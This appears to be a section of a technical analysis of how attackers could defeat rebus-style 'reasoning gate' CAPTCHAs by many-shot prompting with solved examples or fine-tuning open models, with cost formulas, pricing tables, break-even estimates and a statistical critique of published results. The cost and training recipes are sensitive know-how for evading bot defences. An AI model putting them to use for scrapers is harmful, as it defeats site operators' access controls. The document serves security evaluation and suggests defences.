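Asirra, an older CAPTCHA, shows that a large pool doesn't prevent learning. It asked visitors to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs, drawn from a collection of three million. Its designers, Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007), reported in *Asirra* that people could solve it 99.6% of the time. They expected computers to solve no more than one challenge in 54,000 unless machine vision improved greatly.

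Replay would have needed an enormous store of labelled photographs. *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) instead trained a program on the colours and textures of the pictures, and it told cats from dogs correctly 82.7% of the time. A challenge needs 12 correct judgements in a row, so the program could solve about 10.3% of challenges, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

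Golle also examined two rules that Asirra's designers had proposed. He advised against the first, which gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, because it weakened Asirra considerably. The second limited repeated attempts and helped contain the attack. Kumar and colleagues' access rule is lenient like the first, since it requires only three correct answers out of five. Requiring all five would cut o3's chance of getting in from about 70% to 8%, but the chance would fall just as much for an honest agent running o3.

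Ten kinds of object accounted for over 91.5% of the image reCAPTCHA challenges that Sivakorn and colleagues collected. They pointed out that an attacker could train an image-recognition system on just those kinds. Ousat and colleagues note that such solvers have needed retraining whenever providers updated their pools. The operator of a reasoning gate could force some retraining by changing the generator or the word list.

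Golle's program could learn from old photographs because cats resemble one another. A model may have less to learn from old rebuses, because a clue about the siege of Troy has almost nothing in common with one about movements of the earth's crust except the instruction to take the first letter.

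## Many-shot prompting with cached challenges

In many-shot prompting, an attacker puts solved rebuses in the prompt before the new one. This lets the attacker use what the old and new rebuses have in common without training a model.

### How solved examples steer a model

A language model generates each token from all the text before it. After eighty puzzles that each end in a single lower-case word, it is much more likely to end the eighty-first in the same way. It may also pick up how the earlier answers follow from their clues. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, write the process as

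*y*′ = LLM(*x*′ | (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ))

Here *x*′ is the new problem, *y*′ is the model's answer, and each pair (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) is an old problem with its answer. Each example can also include a worked solution, and the model then writes out its own reasoning before answering. Few-shot prompting uses the same formula with only a handful of examples.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) is the standard reference for prompting with larger numbers of examples. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt, for tasks from translation to mathematics, and reported substantial gains over few-shot prompting. Chung and colleagues cite the work as evidence that many-shot prompting can compete with fine-tuning.

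Agarwal's team also tried two variants that need no human-written solutions. In one, a model writes the worked solutions and the researchers keep those that reach the right answer. In the other, the prompt contains only problems. Both could work well on reasoning tasks.

An attacker at a reasoning gate also collects puzzles without solutions. But the first variant requires knowing which answers are right, which the server doesn't reveal. The second doesn't require this, but unsolved rebuses would probably help a model little, because every new puzzle already includes its rules.

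### What solved puzzles can and can't teach

These three short puzzles imitate the gate's style.

| Puzzle | Clue | Answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTE | Physics: the English scientist who set out three laws of motion | Newton | N |
| | Humanities: Homer's epic about a long journey home | Odyssey | O |
| | Chemistry: the metal with atomic number 50 | Tin | T |
| | Biology: the study of how living things interact with their surroundings | Ecology | E |
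| MILK | Geology: molten rock | Magma | M |
| | Chemistry: water in its solid form | Ice | I |
| | Zoology: the largest cat in Africa | Lion | L |
| | Physics: the standard scientific unit of temperature | Kelvin | K |
| NAP | Economics: the currency of Bhutan | Ngultrum | N |
| | Chemistry: a substance that turns blue litmus paper red | Acid | A |
| | Physics: the positively charged particle in an atom's nucleus | Proton | P |

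A model could know every fact in the first puzzle and still get it wrong. If it answers "Isaac Newton" and "The Odyssey", the initials spell ITTE. Solved examples can show it that the gate uses surnames and ignores "the". They can also show when to use a symbol instead of a name, such as *c* for the speed of light in Kumar and colleagues' sample response.

In the second puzzle, "lava" fits the first clue as well as "magma" does, but it gives LILK. Examples with worked solutions in which someone catches a similar mistake can encourage a model to recheck its clues after such a result. A puzzle stored with only its final answer doesn't show any checking.

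The third puzzle depends on a fact. A model that can't name Bhutan's currency is left with _AP, which could be cap, gap, lap, map, nap, rap, sap, tap or zap. Eighty solved puzzles about other subjects won't help find the missing letter unless one of them happens to contain the same clue or solution. If the solution is drawn from 4,000 equally likely words, the chance that it appears among eighty examples is about 2%.

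A missing fact matters less in a longer word, because a model can often guess the word from the other letters, and examples might make it more likely to guess. But most of what examples can teach about a rebus is a short list of conventions, which a capable model may learn from only a few examples.

### Do models learn from the worked steps?

Chung and colleagues tested this with geometry problems and two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They kept every question and final answer in the prompt but replaced all the worked solutions with the one from the first example. If the models learned only from the format and the answers, the change should have made no difference.

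With 16 examples, it made almost no difference whether the steps matched the problems. With 128, Qwen3-8B scored 67.0% with matching steps and 65.8% with mismatched ones, while Qwen3-14B scored 73.1% and 70.6%. The team concludes that the models use the steps. But the percentages are consistent with a test of 479 problems, in which case the differences would be only 6 and 12 answers. Even with mismatched steps, the smaller model kept most of the benefit of the extra examples and the larger one kept about half. Much of the gain therefore came from something other than matching steps, which favours an attacker who has stored answers without reasoning.

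In a separate experiment, the team used models' own worked solutions as examples. These solutions worked better than those supplied with the problems and those written by a stronger model, even when all of the model's own solutions had wrong final answers. The team attributes this to models following reasoning more easily when it resembles their own. The advantage was smaller for more capable models.

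This could ease the attacker's problem with labels. GPT-4o gets 63% of the mixed rebuses wrong, but a wrong attempt can still contain mostly sound work. PECKAGE, for example, has six of its seven letters right. But the maths result may not carry over fully, because examples that submit non-words could teach a model to skip checking that its answer is a real word, the one check that catches many of its mistakes.

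### Where more examples stop helping

Extra examples seem to help most when they contain something the model doesn't already know. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested this by changing the rules of arithmetic and giving models between 0 and 512 examples of the new rules. Without examples, models got about 20% right, which is the share of questions where ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer. The reasoning models GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano improved steadily, then levelled off at around 32 examples. Small models didn't learn the rules at all; Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, for example, scored 19.4% with both 8 and 64 examples.

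*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found no benefit from many-shot prompting where the model was already competent. With eight examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 86.3% on MATH500 and 94.5% on GSM8K, two sets of maths problems, and 57.1% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. With all the available examples, 400 for the maths sets and 250 for the science questions, it performed worse and made more formatting mistakes. A short written summary of the examples worked better than the full set, but no better than eight examples.

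A rebus resembles these school and science questions more than altered arithmetic, because it states its rule and tests general knowledge. The conventions it leaves unstated might fit into a similar summary of a few lines, and an attacker could then get most of the benefit without a long prompt.

Results were more mixed in the largest of these studies, in which Chung and colleagues gave eight models up to 128 examples with worked solutions. On simple classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic, models without a reasoning stage improved steadily with more examples. On reasoning tasks, the same models, including the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, were erratic and often got worse. Reasoning models mostly improved on the maths tasks.

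In a later experiment the team added OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before the team tried reordering the examples.

| Model | Task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Detective stories | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
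| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Detective stories | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

The team describes the Qwen3 models' gains in maths as nearly continuous, but all of Qwen3-14B's gain in geometry came between 64 and 128 examples. GPT-5.2 didn't improve in geometry. On the detective stories, it gained about five points while Qwen3-14B lost about three. So an attacker who doubled the number of examples couldn't count on a better result, even with a reasoning model.

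The order of the examples also affects scores. When the team arranged 64 geometry examples so that the subject changed gradually, GPT-5.2's score rose from 75.4% to 80.8%. This 5.4-point gain is slightly larger than the 3 to 5 points that many-shot prompting gained in Kumar and colleagues' test against the gate, so a different order might have changed those results noticeably. Scores on reasoning tasks also varied more across random orders as the number of examples grew.

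### Can examples shorten the reasoning?

Chung and colleagues found some evidence, from one model on one task, that adding examples can shorten a model's reasoning as well as make its answers more accurate. When they increased the number of geometry examples from 16 to 128, Qwen3-14B used 24% fewer thinking tokens (the tokens it generates while reasoning). Its accuracy also rose, so it used about 31% fewer thinking tokens per correct answer.

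When the team also switched off the thinking stage, Qwen3-14B scored 65.8% in geometry with 128 examples, almost the same as with 16 examples and thinking on. If this also worked for rebuses, it would undermine the gate, because the attacker could replace output with input, which takes less compute. But the team doesn't report how the model did with 16 examples and no thinking, so the extra examples may not explain the score. Rebuses may also need the thinking stage more, since the model has to revise its answers.

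### What the examples cost

Suppose the examples take up *E* tokens, the new puzzle and its instructions *Q* tokens, and the model's response *R* tokens. One attempt then costs

*E* × (price of example tokens) + *Q* × (input price) + *R* × (output price)

Dividing this by the model's accuracy gives the average cost of a correct answer.

The price of the example tokens depends on prompt caching. The provider stores its processed version of a prompt's opening text, and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. The attacker would therefore put the same examples first every time and change only the puzzle at the end. The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's *Pricing* in December 2026 and OpenAI's *Flagship models* in October.

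| Model | Input | Storing in the cache | Reading from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The prices for Haiku, Luna and Sol apply to shorter prompts. OpenAI kept Sol's input, cached-input and output prices when it released GPT-6.2 Sol in November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). Output prices now range from 50 cents to $40 per million tokens, so the $2 assumed in the estimates above suits only a fairly cheap model.

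At Sonnet's and Sol's prices, an output token costs as much as five ordinary input tokens or a hundred cached ones. Suppose an attacker uses 100 solved puzzles of 200 tokens each, and the new puzzle and its instructions take 500 tokens. Suppose also that the model writes 4,500 tokens, which was o3's average on the mixed puzzles. Without the examples, an attempt costs 4.6 cents, nearly all of it for output. The examples add 4 cents at the ordinary input price but only 0.2 cents at the cached price. Their share of the total cost is smaller when a gate makes the model write more.

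Adding examples is much harder to justify on cost for a model that writes little. GPT-4o, one of the models in Kumar and colleagues' test, averaged about 400 output tokens on the mixed puzzles. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists it at $2.50 per million input tokens, $1.25 for cached input and $10 for output. An attempt without examples costs about half a cent, and the same 20,000 tokens of examples add 2.5 cents even when cached, so accuracy would have to rise about sixfold to cover them. Caching cuts the input price by half for GPT-4o but by 95% for Sonnet 5.5 and Sol, which makes long prompts much better value with the newer models.

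Large scrapers benefit most from caching. Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes at the prices in the table, or for an hour if the customer pays twice the input price to store it. Storing the 20,000 tokens for five minutes at Sonnet's price costs 5 cents, which is trivial when spread over thousands of puzzles. For someone who solves one puzzle a day, caching makes the examples more expensive. The discount also disappears if the attacker picks different examples for each puzzle. This may not matter much, since Chung and colleagues found that choosing the most similar examples helped with bank customers' questions but hurt on maths problems and detective stories.

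Very long prompts can cost more per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum of 922,000 input tokens, enough for about 4,600 solved puzzles at 200 tokens each. Beyond 272,000 tokens, or 1,360 puzzles, OpenAI doubles that model's input price and raises its output price by half. Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, even if most of the prompt comes from the cache. Few attackers would have reason to use prompts that long, since the gains in these studies often levelled off or turned erratic by 128 examples.

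Longer prompts also add delay, because the model has to process the whole prompt before it starts to answer. Caching reduces both the delay and the price. The added delay is probably small when the model writes thousands of tokens, since it can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output one token at a time. Anthropic also halves its prices for customers who submit large batches of requests and let it choose when to process them. That wouldn't suit an agent waiting at a gate, but it would make solving the collected puzzles with a model in advance cheaper.

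### Replacing the examples when the gate changes

Many-shot prompting needs no access to a model's weights or to a provider's training service. If a site changes its format, its word list or the model that writes its puzzles, the attacker can swap in new examples for the next attempt. At Sonnet's price, storing a new set of 100 examples costs another 5 cents.

Most of the work is collecting and solving the new puzzles. OpenAI charges $8 per million output tokens for o3, so solving 100 mixed puzzles would cost about $3.60. A site that changed its puzzles every day would therefore add only a few dollars a day to a scraper's costs. The site could defend itself better by varying the rule between puzzles, for example by sometimes asking for the last letter of each answer. A fixed set of examples would then fit fewer of the new puzzles and might mislead the model on the rest.

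The method also works with models that customers can't train. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra and has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.

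## Fine-tuning a model on cached challenges

To fine-tune a model, an attacker needs either a provider that still offers training or an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Three teams that trained CAPTCHA solvers in 2026 all chose open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Their CAPTCHAs used pictures rather than rebuses, but the studies measure how much training on old challenges helps a model solve new ones.

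### How training changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs. Each pair holds a challenge, *x*, and a target, which is the text the model should write in response. The target consists of *n* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The training software computes how probable the model finds each correct token, given the challenge and the target tokens before it. It then combines these probabilities into one number, the loss:

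*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*_*θ*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position *t* from 1 to *n*. The symbol *θ* stands for all the model's weights, and *p*_*θ* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The loss is lower when the model gives the target a higher probability.

Suppose that CAT, the answer to the toy challenge, is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61, and at 90% it is 0.11. The software calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it slightly that way. It adjusts the weights once per batch of pairs, and one pass over all the pairs is an epoch. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 37,621 examples in batches of 64 for three epochs, for a total of 1,764 adjustments.

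Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × *B* × *A*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and *α* sets the strength of the addition. Zhang and colleagues set *r* to 64. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, that means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 3%. An attacker could keep one such adapter for each site's gate and swap them on a single copy of the model.

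### Bare answers and worked solutions

The training target for a rebus could be only the final word, "isles", or a worked solution that lists the five intermediate answers, takes their first letters and then gives the word. Training on final answers alone makes the model more likely to answer immediately, while training on worked solutions makes it more likely to write out similar steps.

When the loss is averaged over all tokens, a long solution leaves the answer with little weight. If a target has 200 tokens of reasoning and 5 of answer, the answer makes up only 2.4% of the average. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, dealt with this by averaging the loss separately over the reasoning and over the actions, such as clicks, and giving each average half the weight.

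Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter model, solved 28.7% of new puzzles before training, 66.4% after training on actions alone and 71.9% after training on actions with the reasoning included. Training on actions alone therefore produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain, which helps an attacker who has stored only answers.

Both teams gave a stronger model the correct solution and told it to write reasoning that led to that solution without giving it away. Zhang's team had a second model reject explanations that gave it away. The method requires correct answers, which an attacker facing a reasoning gate could get by running Kumar and colleagues' published scripts.

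Chen's team also collected about 10,000 failed attempts and had the stronger model explain and correct each one. Without these examples, the 8B model scored 62.9%, nine points lower than with them. The team reports the same score, with the same average number of model calls, for a model trained on half the CAPTCHA data. The match may be a coincidence, but if both figures come from one run, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of corrected mistakes from that of more data. Adding 50% more data to the full set raised the score only to 72.2%.

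### Training on verdicts

Reinforcement learning doesn't need target text. The model attempts a challenge, a checker scores the result, and the software makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Zhang's team and *CaptchaMind* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) use a version in which the model attempts each puzzle several times and the software compares each attempt's score with the average for that puzzle. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the puzzle.

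This method alone therefore does little for a weak model. When Wang's team skipped the supervised stage, their model reached 25.6%, compared with 82.9% after both stages.

An attacker could hardly do this training at a live gate, because the server gives one verdict for a whole set of puzzles and the training needs many scored attempts at the same puzzle. The attacker would need a private copy of the gate with known solutions, which the published scripts could supply.

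### When the training pays for itself

Fine-tuning costs a fixed sum, *F*, instead of lengthening every prompt. If the attacker eventually gets *N* correct answers, each one costs

*F*/*N* + *c*′/*a*′

where *c*′ is the cost of one attempt with the trained model and *a*′ is its accuracy. If the untrained alternative costs *c* per attempt and has accuracy *a*, training pays for itself once *N* exceeds

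*F* / (*c*/*a* − *c*′/*a*′)

None of the three teams reports what its training cost, but we can estimate *F* roughly. Suppose the attacker wants 8,000 rebuses with worked solutions, the number of challenges in Wang's supervised stage. Since o3 solves 61% of mixed puzzles, the attacker needs about 13,100 rebuses to get 8,000 correct solutions. At the rates used earlier, the rebuses would cost $130 to write and $470 to solve. Wang's reinforcement learning took 20 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, which would cost $640 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. The total is about $1,200.

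How soon the attacker recovers the $1,200 depends on what the trained model replaces. An attempt that uses 4,500 output tokens costs 4.6 cents at the prices of Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, or 7.5 cents per correct answer at 61% accuracy. Suppose a small open model, once trained, matched that accuracy with the same number of tokens, and cost 50 cents per million output tokens and 10 cents per million input tokens. Each correct answer would then cost 0.4 cents, and the attacker would recover the $1,200 after about 17,000 correct answers.

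An attacker already using a model that cheap and accurate has less to gain from fine-tuning. If training shortened the model's responses by a third without changing its accuracy, the attacker would save an eighth of a cent per correct answer. Breaking even would take about a million correct answers, or roughly 320,000 visits at five puzzles each. A scraper as busy as those at kernel.org might still reach that number within days if every page required a new visit to the gate.

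Shorter responses weaken a reasoning gate even if accuracy stays the same. Kumar and colleagues suggest that writing a puzzle takes fewer tokens than solving one because the drawn words and fields narrow the generator's search. A solver trained on puzzles from the same bank might also learn to search fewer possibilities, which would shorten its responses.

In the extreme case, a model trained on bare answers would reply with only the word. At Sonnet's prices, each attempt would cost 0.11 cents, nearly all of it for reading the puzzle. Under the three-out-of-five rule, each successful entry costs about 33 cents with the reasoning model in the example above. The model that answers at once would need an accuracy of only 13% to match that cost, before counting the cost of training. But it would have to recall up to eleven facts and assemble their initials without writing anything down, and GPT-4o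 failed on hard puzzles even when it had about 300 tokens for working.

The CAPTCHA studies give only indirect evidence about output length. The larger of Chen's models needed 2.31 calls per solved puzzle before training and 1.38 afterwards. The training examples combined several clicks in one response, which would reduce the number of calls even if the model wrote as many tokens in total.

### New puzzles of familiar types

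All three teams tested their models on new puzzles from the generator that had produced the training puzzles, and all three ended with high scores. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Team | Base model | Puzzle types | Training data | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 8,000 supervised, 8,000 reinforcement | not reported | 68.1 | 82.9 |
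| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 7 | about 160,000 | 24.7 | 78.6 | not used |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 7 | about 160,000 | 39.3 | 84.2 | not used |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 12,000 supervised, 2,643 reinforcement | 11.4 | 70.5 | 71.7 |

Chen's figure is the number of recorded solutions and corrections. The team also mixed in about 73,000 examples of ordinary computer use. The tests had 1,600, 1,000 and 4,000 puzzles respectively.

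Small models trained on the puzzles also beat much stronger models without that training. On Zhang's puzzles, the best commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 69.2% and GPT-5.4 solved 49.4%. On Chen's, GPT-5.4 solved 56.8%. This suggests that an attacker can replace an expensive model with a cheap trained one, at least while the puzzles stay the same.

Some of the improvement came from submitting answers more often rather than from solving puzzles better. Before training, Zhang's model submitted an answer in only 20.5% of attempts. It solved at most 0.5% of the puzzles on the 16 types that require pressing a submit button, and 56.6% on the 4 types that submit automatically. Supervised training raised the submission rate to 96.8%. On the 4 automatic types, where failing to submit was hardly ever the problem, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points, less than half the overall gain.

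The test puzzles weren't wholly new either. Zhang's team found that 6 of the 20 puzzle types shared some pictures between training and test. In one type, which asks for a picture of the same kind of object as an example, 276 of the 282 test pictures had appeared in training. The test puzzles combined the repeated pictures differently, but some of these scores may still partly reflect familiarity with them.

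Reinforcement learning helped Wang's model much more than Zhang's, though the effect varied by task. Wang's model rose from 14% to 71% on a task that requires selecting every picture of a named object, but fell slightly, from 76% to 72.5%, on adding up dice. On the tasks where supervised training had done worst, Wang's team had given extra rewards for marking the relevant parts of the picture. Zhang's model gained only 1.2 points, and each weight update took six to ten hours.

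### Other designers' puzzles

Results were worse on puzzles from other sources. Wang's and Zhang's teams both tested on Open CaptchaWorld, a public collection that shares some puzzle types with their own sets but has different pictures and layouts. To test types absent from training, Chen's and Zhang's teams used 26 kinds of CAPTCHA based on those of real providers, with 100 puzzles of each, and ran them on their own machines. The table gives scores before and after training, separated by an arrow.

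| Trained model | Same types, same generator | Same types, other designers | Types absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, supervised only | 68.1 | 29.8 | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, both stages | 82.9 | 66.2 | not reported |
| Chen and colleagues, 8B Instruct | 24.7 → 78.6 | not tested | 28.2 → 42.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, 32B Instruct | 39.3 → 84.2 | not tested | 31.3 → 42.7 |
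| Zhang and colleagues, supervised only | 11.4 → 70.5 | 9.8 → 47.2 | 0.9 → 13.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, both stages | 11.4 → 71.7 | 9.8 → 51.0 | 0.9 → 20.0 |

Wang's supervised model had the largest drop in accuracy on puzzles from other designers. It solved 45 of 151 (30%), fewer than the untrained Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 77. It would have solved about 72% of the team's own puzzles with the same mix of types. The model trained in both stages dropped much less, from about 86% to 66%. Wang and colleagues credit the rewards it received for marking relevant parts of the picture, but this model had also trained on twice as many puzzles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rewards' effect. They describe a separate training run that left out one type of puzzle, but give no score for it. Their final model solved 71 of 100 CAPTCHAs collected from live websites, including some variants it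 hadn't trained on.

Chen's models gained about a quarter as much on challenge types absent from training as on familiar ones. Even this average overstates how broadly the training transferred, because most of the 8B model's gain came from seven types. Two of these, a sliding puzzle and Google's picture grid, closely resemble puzzles in the training set. The other five come from one provider, Arkose Labs, and the untrained model had solved 4% or less of each, possibly because it couldn't work the controls. The 8B model gained only about one point on average across the remaining 19 types and got worse at nine of them. Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, averaged 46% across all 26 types, ahead of both of Chen's models in the table.

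Zhang's model started much lower and improved by a larger factor, but again learned largely to finish the task. Supervised training raised its submission rate on these types from 12.6% to 53.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 66.9%. Accuracy among submitted attempts rose from about 7% to 25% and then 30%. About 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning came from three types that require reading distorted text. In Chen's study, an untrained Qwen model of similar size scored 28% on the same benchmark through a different interface, so the 0.9% starting point is weak evidence of what such models can see or work out.

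### What carries over to rebuses

These studies probably overstate what training could do against a reasoning gate. *COGNITION* found that untrained models often reason correctly about a visual CAPTCHA in words but fail to turn that reasoning into exact positions. Training can improve a model's aim and teach it to press the right buttons. The answer to a rebus is one typed word, and the o3 agents in Kumar and colleagues' trial got through the gate's web page every time without any training. A capable rebus solver can therefore already do much of what the CAPTCHA solvers learned from training.

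The remaining difficulty is factual knowledge, because a fact learned from one clue rarely helps with another. A model that has learned to line up a sliding piece in one picture, by contrast, can use the same skill on the next.

Rebuses are easier to train for in one respect, because they all follow the same rule. New puzzles from the bank that supplied the training set correspond to the first column of scores, where training worked best. An attacker who trains on Kumar and colleagues' published bank and then visits a site with its own bank faces a task closer to solving other designers' puzzles, on which Wang's supervised model lost more than half its accuracy. A site that changed the rule would be setting a new type of puzzle.

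Chen's corrected mistakes may be the most useful examples for rebuses, since correcting PECKAGE to PACKAGE also requires finding and revising the faulty step. But Chen's model could see from the page that its attempt had failed. If a gate reports only its final decision, a rebus solver has to notice the misspelling on its own.

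## What the two methods gained against reasoning gates

Kumar and colleagues tried both methods on their own rebuses, using four models without a long reasoning stage. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | Unadapted | Many-shot prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 40 (+3) | 34 (−3) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21 | 24 (+3) | 26 (+5) |
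| "Llama-3.1-7B" | 7 | 11 (+4) | 10 (+3) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 9 (+5) | 5 (+1) |

GPT-4.1 nano is a small OpenAI model, and Llama is a family of open models from Meta. The Llama label is probably a mistake, because the smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion weights.

Many-shot prompting raised every model's score by 3 to 5 percentage points. Gemma, the weakest model, had the largest proportional gain, more than doubling its score, while GPT-4o's rose by about a twelfth. Fine-tuning did better than many-shot prompting only on GPT-4.1 nano, and it lowered GPT-4o's score. On average, many-shot prompting added 3.75 points and fine-tuning added 1.5. The team suspects that fine-tuning overfits to the cached puzzles.

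The team saw no noticeable difference in token counts between the fine-tuned and unadapted models, although shorter answers would have helped an attacker as much as more accurate ones. It doesn't report the counts for this comparison or the length of answers under many-shot prompting. The team probably trained on worked solutions, because a model trained only on final answers would normally stop writing out its working.

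Examples also gave only small gains on picture rebuses. *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight* (2026) tests models on pictures that stand for common phrases. With three solved examples in the prompt, the best model got only 8.08% exactly right. This is a loose comparison, because three examples are very few and part of the difficulty is seeing the picture correctly.

### What the team leaves out

Kumar and colleagues don't report how many solved puzzles they put in the prompt, how many they trained on or how many they tested on, and they give no margins of error. GPT-4o's score without either method matches its 37% on the mixed-difficulty puzzles, so they probably used that set.

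These gaps make it hard to extrapolate from the results. If the prompt held twenty examples, a longer one might do better, but if it held a thousand, the gains had probably levelled off. A training run on a few hundred puzzles would also be weak evidence of what an attacker with thousands could achieve.

The team also didn't adapt a reasoning model, although reasoning models have far more output to cut. The experiment therefore can't show whether practice would shorten long reasoning, which would weaken a reasoning gate most.

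In August 2026, the team's project page still cited only the 2025 preprint and reported no new test. Xu and Li (2026) ran the closest experiment with newer models in *Proof-of-Agentness*. They wanted a challenge that would show that a visitor is using a language model at all. Each of their 100 challenges was a report of 591 to 1,090 words followed by a question about its facts, designed to be easy for language models and hard for simple scripts.

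Eight models solved 85% to 100% of these challenges, with average outputs ranging from 9 to 308 tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the cheapest models on sale, solved 96% with 66 output tokens. Small models can therefore find and combine facts in a text while writing very little. A rebus is harder in one way, because the model has to supply the facts from memory, so these scores can't replace a new test of the gate.

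### Could the differences be chance?

The answer depends mostly on the number of test puzzles. Suppose it was 100, which is also the number of puzzles the team used when it counted how many had no solution. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its measured accuracy on *n* puzzles has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

GPT-4o's score of 37% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. The difference between two such scores, each from a separate set of 100 puzzles, has a standard error of 6.9 points, more than twice the 3-point gain from many-shot prompting. Even if the examples had no effect, the two scores would differ by 3 points or more about 70% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 16.

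The next table shows how many puzzles per condition an experiment would need to have an 80% chance of detecting the reported difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Reported scores | Puzzles needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unadapted and many-shot | 37% and 40% | 4,100 |
| GPT-4o, unadapted and fine-tuned | 37% and 34% | 4,000 |
| GPT-4o, many-shot and fine-tuned | 40% and 34% | 1,000 |
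| GPT-4.1 nano, unadapted and fine-tuned | 21% and 26% | 1,100 |
| Llama, unadapted and many-shot | 7% and 11% | 800 |
| Gemma 3 4B, unadapted and many-shot | 4% and 9% | 380 |

These numbers assume different puzzles in each condition. Giving both versions of a model the same puzzles requires fewer of them, because neither version can get an easier set by chance. If, out of every 100 puzzles, the examples turned eight failures into successes and five successes into failures, about 1,100 puzzles would be enough to detect GPT-4o's 3-point gain. The team may have tested this way, but nobody else can check without the individual results.

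All four models improved with many-shot prompting, which is somewhat better evidence of an effect than any single model's gain. If the examples did nothing and each model's score was equally likely to rise or fall, all four would rise one time in sixteen. Pooling the scores, again with 100 puzzles per model, gives 84 correct answers out of 400 with examples and 69 without. That gain of 1.4 standard errors is suggestive but not conclusive. Fine-tuning reached 75 out of 400, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

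Many-shot prompting therefore seems likely to help slightly, which is consistent with what solved examples could plausibly teach about the gate's conventions. The evidence that fine-tuning harms GPT-4o is much weaker, since it consists of one 3-point drop.

### From accuracy to cost per access

If the reported scores are right, a few points of accuracy can still matter, because the gate's access rule magnifies them. An attacker who fails has to start again with a new set. On average, getting in once takes 1 ÷ (chance of access) attempts, so

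cost per access = (puzzles per attempt × tokens per puzzle) ÷ (chance of access)

A site can choose how strict to be. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o under the three-out-of-five rule and a stricter seven-out-of-ten rule, assuming that the model always writes 400 tokens per puzzle and that its successes are independent.

| GPT-4o | Correct | Access, 3 of 5 | Output tokens per access | Access, 7 of 10 | Output tokens per access |
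|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 34% | 22% | 9,100 | 2.2% | 181,000 |
| Unadapted | 37% | 27% | 7,500 | 3.6% | 112,000 |
| Many-shot | 40% | 32% | 6,300 | 5.5% | 73,000 |

Under the stricter rule, the 3-point gain from many-shot prompting cuts output per access by 35%, compared with 16% under the lenient rule. The loss from fine-tuning also has a larger effect, raising output per access by about 60%. A site that sets a strict rule to keep weak models out therefore increases how much an attacker gains by improving one.

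With examples, the weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, becomes about 250 times more likely to get seven out of ten right, but its chance rises only from one in 57 million to one in 220,000, so it remains useless to an attacker under that rule. Under the three-out-of-five rule, its chance rises from 0.06% to 0.6%, which might be enough for someone running the model on hijacked machines if the site doesn't limit failed attempts.

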